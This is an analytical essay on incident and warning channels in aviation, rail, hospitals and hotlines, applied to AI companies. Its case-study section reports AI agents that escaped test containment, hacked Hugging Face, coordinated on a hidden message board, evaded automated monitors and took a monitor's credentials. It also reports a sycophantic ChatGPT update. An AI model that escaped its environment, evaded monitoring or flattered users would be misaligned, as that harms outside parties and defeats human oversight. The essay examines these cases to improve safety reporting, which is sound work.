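### How far the comparison with AI holds

The largest difference between aviation and AI is what reporters have to gain. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation may keep her licence, which the government can offer because it issues the licence. An AI tester has no licence and is more likely to fear for her job, reputation or shares, which a regulator's waiver would not protect. ASAP is the closer model because the employer joins the agreement, but it also relies on unions, which barely exist in AI, and on a regulator that already supervises the industry.

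ASRS waives penalties for individuals, not for an airline that trained them badly. In a comment on Accascina's article, one reader argues that lawmakers would find it hard to offer immunity to AI companies after several recent failures to contain their models. That may well be true, but it is no reason to deny protection to an employee who reports such a failure. An AI reporting law could protect the employee while leaving the company fully liable.

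Aviation also benefits from common equipment. Many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports using the same phrases, so TWA could have learned from United's near miss. Similarly, thousands of organisations may use one developer's AI model after its release, and a hospital that discovers a fault can warn a bank that uses the same version. Before release, though, only the developer's staff and a few outside testers may have access, and the developer may replace the model before anyone has collected enough reports to see a pattern. Lessons about training and monitoring methods that developers have in common are the most likely to transfer between them, but companies often prefer to keep those methods secret.

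The AI field could copy NASA's role more easily. Governments could fund a public body that has technical knowledge, no power to punish and no product to sell. Accascina complains that SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing AI failures, has no such body. Finding independent staff would be difficult. ASRS can hire retired pilots and controllers, whose knowledge remains useful for years, but there are few retired AI testers and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. The public body might need to employ people on leave from AI companies, with strict rules about what information they can take back to their employers.

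The reader who doubted immunity for AI companies also pointed out that controllers and radar operators can see what aircraft do without a pilot's report. Pilots therefore have more reason to report their own mistakes, since the FAA may find out anyway, and investigators can estimate how many events go unreported. Outsiders can sometimes see AI failures too. The reader noted that Hugging Face detected an intrusion involving OpenAI on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. But if a model behaves strangely inside its developer's own systems, the only record may be in logs that the developer controls. Like aviation investigators, the developer could still estimate underreporting by using those logs to compare how often its safeguards blocked a model with how often staff reported a concern.

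## Rail, hospitals and company hotlines: measured results

Aviation's records show what people report, but rarely whether reporting makes flying safer. A few studies in other fields have compared a channel's reports with an outside measure, such as derailments, patients' charts or lawsuits. One of the most thorough followed four American railway sites for five years each.

### Four railway pilots

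American railways were an unpromising place for confidential reporting. Under a 1908 law, injured railway workers can claim compensation only by proving that the railroad was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. So workers and managers each have a financial reason to blame the other.

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, began piloting its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. Like ASRS, it protects reporters from some penalties and has an outside body, now NASA, handle their reports. It adds a peer review team at each railroad, in which union members, managers and a federal inspector analyse the reports and recommend changes to senior managers.

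*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) studied the pilots at two freight and two passenger railroads. The table shows the main results for derailments. "Human-factor" derailments are those the railroad attributes to people's actions rather than to other causes, such as a broken rail.

| Site | Comparison over time | Change in derailments | Change where there was no C3RS |
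|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | Before and after C3RS led to changes | Human-factor derailments fell 41%, from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved | No significant change (2.15 to 2.35) |
| 2 (passenger) | Months of low and high use | Derailments from damaged switches fell 30%, from 0.80 to 0.56 a month | Not measured |
| 3 (passenger) | Before and after C3RS began | Yard derailments fell 20%, from 3.2 to 2.6 a month (not significant) | Not measured |
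| 4 (freight) | Before and after C3RS led to changes | Human-factor derailments fell 41%, from 3.8 to 2.2 a year (not significant) | Fell 39%, from 103 to 62 a year |

Derailments fell by 41% at both Site 1 and Site 4. C3RS may well have contributed to the fall at Site 1, because derailments barely changed at a similar site on the same railroad. At Site 4, something else was probably responsible, because derailments fell almost as much in areas without the programme. The evaluators emphasise that derailments fell at three of the four sites, but two of those three had no comparison site.

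Site 1's result has weaknesses too. Its derailment rate started at more than twice the comparison site's, so it may have had more room to improve regardless of what managers did. It also had a second safety programme. But the result fits the changes managers made. They added a camera to the yard and put reflective targets on switches so crews could see which way the switches were set.

Site 2's use of the channel rose and fell, so the evaluators could compare months with and without reports. Trains there sometimes ran through a switch set for another track and damaged it. Crews used to repair the damage themselves to avoid discipline, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once C3RS protected them, they told a supervisor, who had the switch repaired properly. Derailments from damaged switches were 30% lower in months with at least one report of such damage. The evaluators estimate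 that the reduction would have been close to 50% if the C3RS years had not been unusually snowy.

Derailments rose again when those reports stopped, which steady improvement at the railroad would not explain. However, the evaluators chose this way of dividing the months after interviewing staff, and only seven months of the pilot counted as low use.

Protection seems to have helped Site 2 more than analysis did. The review team was unsure whether its longer-term measures worked, since crews kept running through switches. People at AI companies probably also fix some problems without reporting them. An engineer who finds a monitor switched off might turn it back on without telling anyone, and then nobody would check what the model did while the monitor was off.

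Some outcomes stop being useful measures once a channel protects people who report from penalties. Speeding was the most common subject of reports, but the evaluators could not judge progress by counting engineers who lost their certification, because filing a report could prevent that penalty. For the same reason, the 39% fall in discipline hearings at Site 3, which saved the railroad an estimated $890,000, is not evidence that employees broke fewer rules.

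### The site with the most reports

Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site but benefited least from them. Many of its reports lacked the detail the review team needed to find a cause. According to Ranney and colleagues, workers distrusted management's motives and came to treat a report as a "get out of jail free" card. Managers had introduced a harsher discipline system during the pilot, and the programme had lost its senior sponsor. In one dispute, the company disciplined a worker for an offence related to his report, and he lost six months of work.

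At Site 4, the share of workers willing to file a report fell from 82% to 62%. Among those unwilling at the end, 55% thought the process was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% expected no change. At Sites 1 and 2, the willing share rose from about half to 83%.

The site tried to get fuller accounts by requiring every member of a crew to report if they wanted protection. Local union officials supported the idea but their national union did not, and the site withdrew from the programme. Its experience shows that a channel that receives many reports may be achieving very little, although one site cannot establish that a high number of reports is a bad sign.

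Survey scores could also have misled managers. Workers' ratings of their supervisors improved at all four sites, including Site 4. Better relations with supervisors are worth having and may encourage people to speak up outside the channel, but they did not reliably come with fewer derailments.

Site 1 later left the program despite good results, because it feared that NASA's national database would not keep the site and its employees anonymous. A leading AI company might have the same worry about a shared database, since a description of an unreleased model's abilities could identify its developer.

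### A larger programme with weaker evidence

C3RS has since spread to many more railroads, but few of them measure what it achieves. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found only one information source that formally tracked reports, the changes that followed and safety data. Accident rates were lower at participating railroads in some comparisons but not consistently over time, and the analysis could not separate the effects of C3RS from those of other safety measures.

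The changes themselves were often modest. Multer and colleagues classified 232 of them:

- 43.5% were administrative or organisational, such as a new procedure.
- 27.2% were symbolic, such as a sign.
- 15.5% were engineering changes.
- 13.8% were behavioural.

Written communication alone accounted for about a fifth. Notices take little time or money to issue, but they depend on people reading and remembering them. If testers report that a model accepts false corrections, the equivalent would be a memo telling users to watch for the problem, with no change to the training process.

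Reports that lacked detail also remained a problem. NASA telephones the people who submitted them, but only 50 to 60% respond. Some may not trust the process, and others don't answer because the call comes from an unknown number. Response rates rose after railroads ran refresher training. An AI channel could avoid some missed calls if its form asked for a preferred time and contact method.

Metro-North, a passenger railroad near New York, went further than most by hiring a full-time manager to run C3RS, analyse data for the review team and deal with unions and other departments. Multer and colleagues present this as a model for other railroads, which seems sensible because most review team members can spend only a small part of their working time on the programme. However, the evaluation does not isolate the manager's effect on accidents.

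### What hospital reports miss

Hospital research shows that report counts can mislead. Amy Edmondson, a management scholar, expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. But her study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), found higher recorded error rates in units whose staff rated their leadership more highly. An observer who did not know the error rates found that staff in the units with higher recorded rates discussed mistakes more openly.

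The likely explanation is that these units hid fewer errors. But the study covered only eight units and relied partly on staff disclosing mistakes, so it could not establish how many errors each unit really made.

The US health department's Office of Inspector General used a measure that depends less on openness. Reviewers looked for harm in the medical records of Medicare patients, who are mostly aged 65 or over, and the office then checked whether hospitals had captured the same events. In 2012, it found that hospitals had missed 86% of them. Its 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that they had missed 49%.

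Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) calls this progress, while the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page describes the newer results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier. Calling it progress may be too generous, because the 2012 study concerned incident reporting systems, whereas the 2025 figure also counts events as captured if other hospital surveillance detected them.

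The remaining 51% includes events that hospitals may not have captured. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the inspector general received answers about 266 harm events from 154 hospitals and could not tell whether the hospitals had captured 16% of the events, so they definitely captured only about 35%.

Much of the gap concerned what counts as harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the hospitals' explanations. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and 16% fell outside the hospital's criteria, which sometimes covered only serious injury or death. Staff agreed they should have captured 8%.

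Fear may have mattered even though it is missing from this list. The hospitals were answering in 2023 about patients discharged in October 2018, and few institutions would tell a government inspector that their nurses were afraid to report. Still, the answers suggest that promising to protect staff would leave many events unreported, because staff did not think there was anything to report.

This could easily happen in AI. Engineers who see invented facts as a known limitation of language models may not report one that appears in a new and more dangerous setting. A channel could ask people to report known problems that have become more frequent, harder to notice or more harmful.

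Staff in the 2012 study did not voluntarily report any of the "never events", serious errors that should never happen. PSNet attributes the study's poor reporting partly to confusion about what to report. Clearer definitions have been slow to arrive. The inspector general recommended a uniform list of reportable events in 2012 and common definitions of harm in 2025. Its website lists the second recommendation as unimplemented at both responsible agencies.

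Hospitals also left events unreported when the law required them to report. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, covered 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, but they reported only five. A third is a low rate for compulsory reporting, although 15 events are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

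Inviting more kinds of people to report may uncover more problems. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which healthcare providers' reports most often revealed new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also identified some. Customers and contract testers might similarly notice faults in an AI model that the developer's staff miss.

### Collecting reports without learning from them

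Hospitals often fail to use the reports they do receive. The inspector general found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer. This supports a long-standing criticism from patient safety researchers. *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems* (Kaveh Shojania, 2008) questioned how much hospitals gained from collecting large numbers of incident reports. *The problem with incident reporting* (Carl Macrae, 2016) argued that healthcare had copied aviation's collection of reports without paying enough attention to the investigation and learning that made them useful.

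Woodier, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, questions the value of learning directly from near misses in patient safety, although it appears to help in other safety-critical industries. Those industries feed near misses into safety management systems, which the National Health Service had not adopted at the time. This is a reason for an AI company to decide who will investigate concerns before it invites staff to report them.

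People who report problems involving medical software may not know that software caused them. A nurse who sees a wrong dose on a screen, for example, may be unable to tell whether a colleague, a database or a model produced it. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices known to use machine learning. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%), but another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. Because the review covered only these devices, it does not show how common AI faults are in ordinary hospital reports. Forms that automatically record the software and its version would help investigators more than asking staff to guess the cause.

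### Company hotlines and lawsuits

Company hotlines provide far more data, though mostly about misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. According to Security Magazine, the records covered 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems.

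The researchers' main result, reported in an article hosted by NAVEX Global (2018), was that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use went with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. If hotline use followed a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above average would use its hotline more than about five in six firms.

Some executives told the researchers that their goal was to receive no reports. Any company can achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that more reports indicate that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily that the firm has more of them.

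The correlation between heavier hotline use and fewer lawsuits does not establish that one causes the other. Firms with more active hotlines also tended to be older and more profitable, and good management could produce both a busy hotline and fewer lawsuits. Every firm in the data had a hotline from the same vendor, so the study compares heavy use with light use and cannot show what happens when a company introduces a hotline. Lawsuits are also an indirect measure of harm, because a firm that hears of a problem early might fix it, or might quietly settle with the victim before anyone sues.

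Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that the researchers assessed hotline use by how many employees took part, how much information they gave and how often management followed up. This measure, which is broader than volume, helps reconcile the hotline study with the railway pilots, where Site 4 had plenty of participation but its reports lacked detail and few changes followed.

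The hotlines mostly dealt with matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. An employee who sees a colleague steal has less doubt about what she saw than a tester who thinks a model has become too agreeable. The study is therefore better evidence for encouraging reports of misconduct at AI companies than for setting up a channel for technical doubts.

### Near misses in the armed services

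The US Defense Department asked CNA, a research organisation, how the armed services could use near misses better. In *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting*, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) recommend prioritising reports by how serious the event could have been and using language models to help sort them. They also urge organisations to tell people what came of their reports, though they recognise this is harder when reports are anonymous. A channel can partly solve this problem by publishing its responses or giving each anonymous sender a code to look up a reply.

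These recommendations are based on a comparison of the data that different systems collect and on discussions with 19 experts. Six worked with systems in the armed services, and 13 came from fields such as healthcare, retail and construction. Nana and colleagues did not measure whether any of the systems reduced accidents, so the review mainly reports professional opinion rather than testing it.

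The effort of filing a report seems to be a serious problem in at least one service, the Navy. Its reporting system requires about 137 data elements per report, according to *Top Naval Safety Experts Convene to Enhance Incident Reporting* (Mapp, 2024). More than 60 safety experts met in August 2024 to improve the system, after what the Navy described as overwhelming feedback from users at an earlier review. An investigator may want that much information about a crash, but few sailors would provide it to report a rope that looked worn, so the two kinds of report should have separate forms.

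### Why channels last or decay

Railway channels have depended heavily on a few people. At Site 2, injuries were 18% lower while the review team was making changes intended to prevent them. Then many of its members left at once, their replacements took a while to learn the job, and injuries returned to roughly their old rate for a little over a year. The evaluators asked the review team which changes could plausibly have affected injuries, so the comparison was not fully independent. Even so, the return to the old rate suggests that a channel needs ongoing work after it is set up.

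When the pandemic began, C3RS reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, partly because railroads ran fewer trains. Railroads also lost employees who understood the programme, including managers who knew why it mattered. By May 2024, reporting had not returned to its 2018 peak, even though more railroads were taking part.

A newer pilot struggled from the start. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers three terminals of a large freight railroad, which planned to run C3RS for 12 months and later extended it to about 18. Earlier safety initiatives had ended after a year, and review team members thought this might have made employees wary of another short one. The railroad introduced the programme over two days where crews reported for work, so anyone who was absent or joined later missed the training.

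Each terminal had its own review team, whose local knowledge helped it make sense of vague reports. But lessons from one terminal did not reach the others. One team replaced some outdated terminology and agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, yet it did not recommend a wider change. Separate channels for each AI product team could also benefit from local knowledge, but they could miss shared problems unless someone reads the reports from all of them.

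Other reporting systems share some of C3RS's features. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* reviewed 12 near-miss systems outside medicine and found that ten were confidential and two anonymous. Most gave feedback to the people they served, and some offered legal immunity. This shows what designers prefer, but it doesn't show that these features make the systems work.

| Feature | Evidence in its favour | How firmly established |
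|---|---|---|
| Protection that managers honour in disputes | Crews at Site 2 stopped hiding damaged switches; trust fell at Site 4 after disputes over discipline | Moderately: the mechanism is clear, but few sites tested it |
| Reports with enough detail to investigate | Site 4 had many thin reports and no measurable effect on derailments | Moderately: Site 4 had several other problems |
| Action on what people report | Sites 1 and 2 improved on problems that they worked on | Moderately: only Site 1 had a supportive comparison site |
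| Feedback | Railway workers without it doubted that their reports mattered; CNA recommends it | Weakly: mostly interviews and expert opinion |
| Confidential rather than anonymous reports | Most of the 12 systems chose confidentiality | Weakly: no direct comparison of results |
| Senior support and stable staffing | The three more successful railway sites had a senior champion; turnover weakened Site 2 | Moderately: the pattern recurs, but the sample is small |

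None of these studies randomly assigned which workplaces got a channel. A large AI company could run such a test fairly cheaply by opening a new channel to its testing teams in random order over several months. It could compare how many planted faults each team reported and how quickly somebody fixed them. Teams still waiting for the channel would need another way to raise urgent concerns.

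## Case reports: warnings before AI failures

Most of the evidence about what happens to warnings inside AI companies comes from case histories. In four prominent cases between 2018 and 2026, people at the company noticed a problem before the harm occurred. In one, a warning reached executives only five days before a death. In another, the company asked its testers for their opinion and then overruled them.

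### Uber's self-driving cars, 2018

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the unit's head, its vice-president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, which later published the email, reports that Miller called the software dangerous. He also warned that the backup drivers, who had to take over when the software failed, were poorly trained and could keep their jobs after repeated mistakes.

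Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also complained that Uber had not properly investigated near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. He left the company that month.

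On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car with one operator struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The board's criticisms overlapped with Miller's. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, despite having no experience in safety management. Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars.

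That decision also removed the person best placed to report a distracted driver. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, but using a phone while driving was grounds for dismissal, so few had a reason to report themselves. Nobody ever reported the Tempe operator. Supervisors seldom checked recordings from the cars' inward-facing cameras unless someone had already reported a possible violation. When Uber did check, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

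Operators could also report odd behaviour by the car with one or two touches on a tablet. Yet the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians and Uber trained them to expect it. The unit had no one responsible for turning what operators knew into a software requirement.

Miller's figures would have needed checking. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, about two a month, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's "nearly every other day" would mean about 14 damaged cars in February alone. Both figures could be right, since Miller may have counted minor damage and cars that people were driving themselves. Five days was too short to settle the question, but Uber could have put two people in each car immediately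 by running fewer cars.

When Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, it had two people in each car and a separate safety department. It had also introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee raise an issue and ask for testing to stop. This is especially useful for staff who, unlike Miller, cannot easily email the head of the unit.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

Before OpenAI releases a new version of a ChatGPT model, experienced staff spend time talking to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". In spring 2025, some of these testers said that an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some were worried about its tone and style. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

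The testers' remarks reached the people deciding on the release, who weighed them against other evidence. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had picked up on something its other measurements missed.

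The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials also count those ratings. A model that had learned to get good ratings would therefore do well in the trial even if its answers had become worse for the users rating them. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, so their doubts were more independent of the training than the users' ratings were.

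Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' judgement. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic to OpenAI. It points out that odd models are common during development, that diagnosing them can be very hard, and that relying on testers' judgement feels risky.

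The right view depends on how often testers have the same feeling about a sound model. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers find six of those odd, along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only a quarter of the 24 odd-seeming updates would be faulty. Cancelling all 24 would waste 18 sound ones, but releasing them all on schedule would let six serious faults through. Delaying release for a few days, so that someone can ask the testers for examples and build a test around them, seems better than accepting or dismissing a vague concern at once.

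OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The promise about qualitative signals matters most for early warning because it lets testers stop a release before they can measure what is wrong. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, since companies rarely announce updates they decided not to release.

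### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-detection systems detected the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees flagged the account. The two versions are compatible if software found the account and staff then reviewed it.

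About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to the Journal's report, which The Decoder summarizes in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, according to The Standard. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

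In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police with information about her after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community to apologise.

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The warning had reached people with the authority to act, so an easier reporting form or stronger protection for staff would probably have changed nothing. The disagreement was about how much evidence the company should need before telling an outside body.

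OpenAI argued that alerting the authorities more widely could cause unintended harm, which is a serious objection. To use invented numbers, if 5,000 accounts a year looked equally alarming and one of their users went on to attack someone, reporting them all would also send police to 4,999 people who were writing fiction, venting or testing the software. An armed visit might harm some of them, and others might stop telling anyone about violent thoughts.

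A company has options between banning an account and calling the police. When staff who have read the messages disagree with their leaders, it could ask a threat assessment specialist for a second opinion. A ban alone also weakens early warning, because the company can no longer see what the person would have written next on that account.

Judging OpenAI's decision fairly would require the messages themselves and the number of similar accounts its staff reviewed that year. In June 2025, its employees and leaders had to decide without knowing that this user would later kill people. The employees who wanted to call the police look obviously right now because we know about the killings.

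### AI agents at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were working as agents, which can take long series of actions on their own. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

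| Date | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July problem did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after an internal service failed | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
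| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack on its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI staff, comparing evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

The worst of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the team's observation in May and two weeks after the first security alert. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

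OpenAI's staff had found the message board twice, first in late May, when the internal team saw an agent using it, and again when responders investigated the alert on 27 June. But the leaders who dealt with the failed service eight days later were not aware of it. They fixed what looked like an ordinary security problem, and the rebuilding happened to erase the board. The agents had set up another by 8 July.

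OpenAI does not say whom, if anyone, the internal team told in May. The remedy depends on what happened. If the team told no one because strange agent behaviour had become routine, staff need examples of what to report. If it filed a report that nobody connected with later alerts, the company needs someone to read reports from different teams and look for connections.

An outside review did not settle this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the models had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July, began a month after the team's observation and ended before OpenAI discovered the break-in. An accident investigator like the NTSB would normally also look at how the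 organisation handled earlier warnings.

OpenAI is adding an escalation protocol to its plan for safety incidents. The protocol will sort worrying model behaviour by severity, whether an employee or a monitor notices it, and specify who can pause the activity. The company intends the triggers to include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the team had seen signs of both in May. The protocol should also help on-call staff, who had no clear rules for this kind of behaviour when they had to decide whether to interrupt a test on 27 June.

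The delay after the break-in had a different cause. OpenAI did not know that its agents had entered Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose. Its co-founder, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (TechCentral, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). A standing contact at every laboratory, whom victims could ask to search recent test logs, might have linked the attack to OpenAI several days sooner.

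Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told the same outlet that laboratories and government evaluators could not adequately contain such agents, monitor them and inform affected parties. Legal duties might not have helped either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies only to models a company has placed on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

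Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The companies may have searched their logs more carefully after OpenAI's disclosure, which would point to weak detection. Or they may have already known and decided that they could no longer keep quiet, which would point to weak incentives to share warnings early.

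### Can automated monitoring replace human reports?

Engineers could reasonably object that human reports are too slow for systems like these. About 1,200 agents sent some 70,000 messages on the unauthorised board. A person reading one message a minute, eight hours a day, would need 146 days to read them all. Automated monitoring also produced the 19 July alert that finally led OpenAI to the intrusion. The company later ran the automatic review system from its public products on records of the incident, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI is now spending much more on software that monitors its models' written reasoning.

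This supports more monitoring, but it is a weak argument for doing without human reports. People noticed the agents' behaviour in May, a month before the first security alert in the timeline. The tool did raise an alert on 27 June, but the staff who received it decided that the test could continue. A more sensitive tool would not have changed that decision. A report from the May team might have, by showing that the behaviour was neither new nor confined to one test.

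Agents may also try to evade monitoring. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents got past automated checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face but tried less hard to hide from people. The agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A company that relies on one monitoring system has to consider what it would still know if an agent disabled or misled that system.

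Monitoring results can look better than they should after an incident. OpenAI sensibly used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, but the improved monitor's success on this incident is little evidence that it would recognise an unfamiliar one. The April 2025 update illustrates the problem. The release process had no sycophancy test because nobody had yet made one a condition of release, and the testers felt that something was wrong but could not name it.

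People are also very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable, according to the research review in the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash. Uber could have compensated for this by regularly checking the recordings from its inward-facing cameras. Monitoring and reporting could each have filled gaps in the other.

How much staff reports add to an automated monitor depends on whether staff notice problems the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of every 100 serious problems. If staff report 30% of those 20, the number missed falls to 14. But if staff look only at cases the monitor selects, they will find almost none of the 20. An AI company should therefore have some people read raw transcripts the monitor has not selected, and give them a way to report behaviour that fits no existing category.

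### The warnings nobody hears about

These four warnings became widely known because something went wrong afterwards. A warning seldom makes the news if it is mistaken or if it leads a company to quietly fix the problem. The public record therefore makes ignored warnings look more typical, and the people who gave them look more reliable, than they may be.

In 2020, another manager in Uber's self-driving unit sent the company's chief executive a 1,500-word email, writing that something had to be said "before a disaster befalls us". Efrati, the journalist who had revealed Miller's email, reported it three weeks later in an article about the unit's slow progress and infighting. If a car had killed someone that week, people would probably now cite the email alongside Miller's, even though the death would not have changed its value as a warning about the software.

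Counting known cases can mislead. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have ten serious failures in a year, and at each company six of the failures follow a warning that managers ignored.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings that managers acted on, preventing a failure | 24 | 0 |
| Correct warnings that managers ignored | 6 | 6 |
| Failures without a warning | 4 | 4 |
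| Mistaken warnings | 970 | 20 |

Outsiders see six ignored warnings at each company, but an investigator who looks only at those would miss the differences between the companies. Company A received 1,000 warnings, of which only 3% were correct, and it acted on 80% of the correct ones. Almost a quarter of Company B's warnings were correct, but it acted on none of those. Company A has the better safety record relative to the hazards it faced, though its managers have a much harder job sorting reports.

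Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators search old emails and chat messages much more thoroughly after a failure than after an uneventful release. Because they know which remark to look for, it stands out from hundreds of others that seemed just as important at the time. Pilots' complaints about the Boeing 737 MAX, including some that probably concerned a different fault, also seemed more significant in hindsight.

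A fair count would have to start before anyone knows the outcome. For each concern, the company would record the date, the version of the system, what the reporter thought might happen and how likely she thought it was. It would also record who received the concern, what they decided and why. Remarks in meetings and on internal chat would have to count too, since many early doubts are never formally reported. After a fixed period, such as six months, someone would check what had happened in every case, including those the recipient closed as unimportant. The company would also list releases that nobody had raised concerns about, to show how often failures occur without a warning.

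Warnings that managers act on are the hardest to evaluate. If a company delays a release and no harm follows, the tester may have prevented a failure or raised a false alarm. Unlike airlines and railways, AI companies can keep the withheld version and test it safely later, using methods that did not exist when the tester complained. Reviewers who do not know which versions worried the testers could judge the results.

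For warnings about users, OpenAI could count how many accounts its staff considered referring to the police, how many it referred, and how often the police found a real threat. It cannot easily learn what happened to the people it did not refer, but if privacy law allowed it, the police could match a sample of those accounts against records of later violent offences.

Companies may not want to publish records that could help someone sue them. An independent body could collect the records confidentially and publish only totals. For the April 2025 update, the most useful total would be the number of earlier updates that also felt slightly off to OpenAI's testers but caused no trouble.

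## Channels for staff inside AI companies

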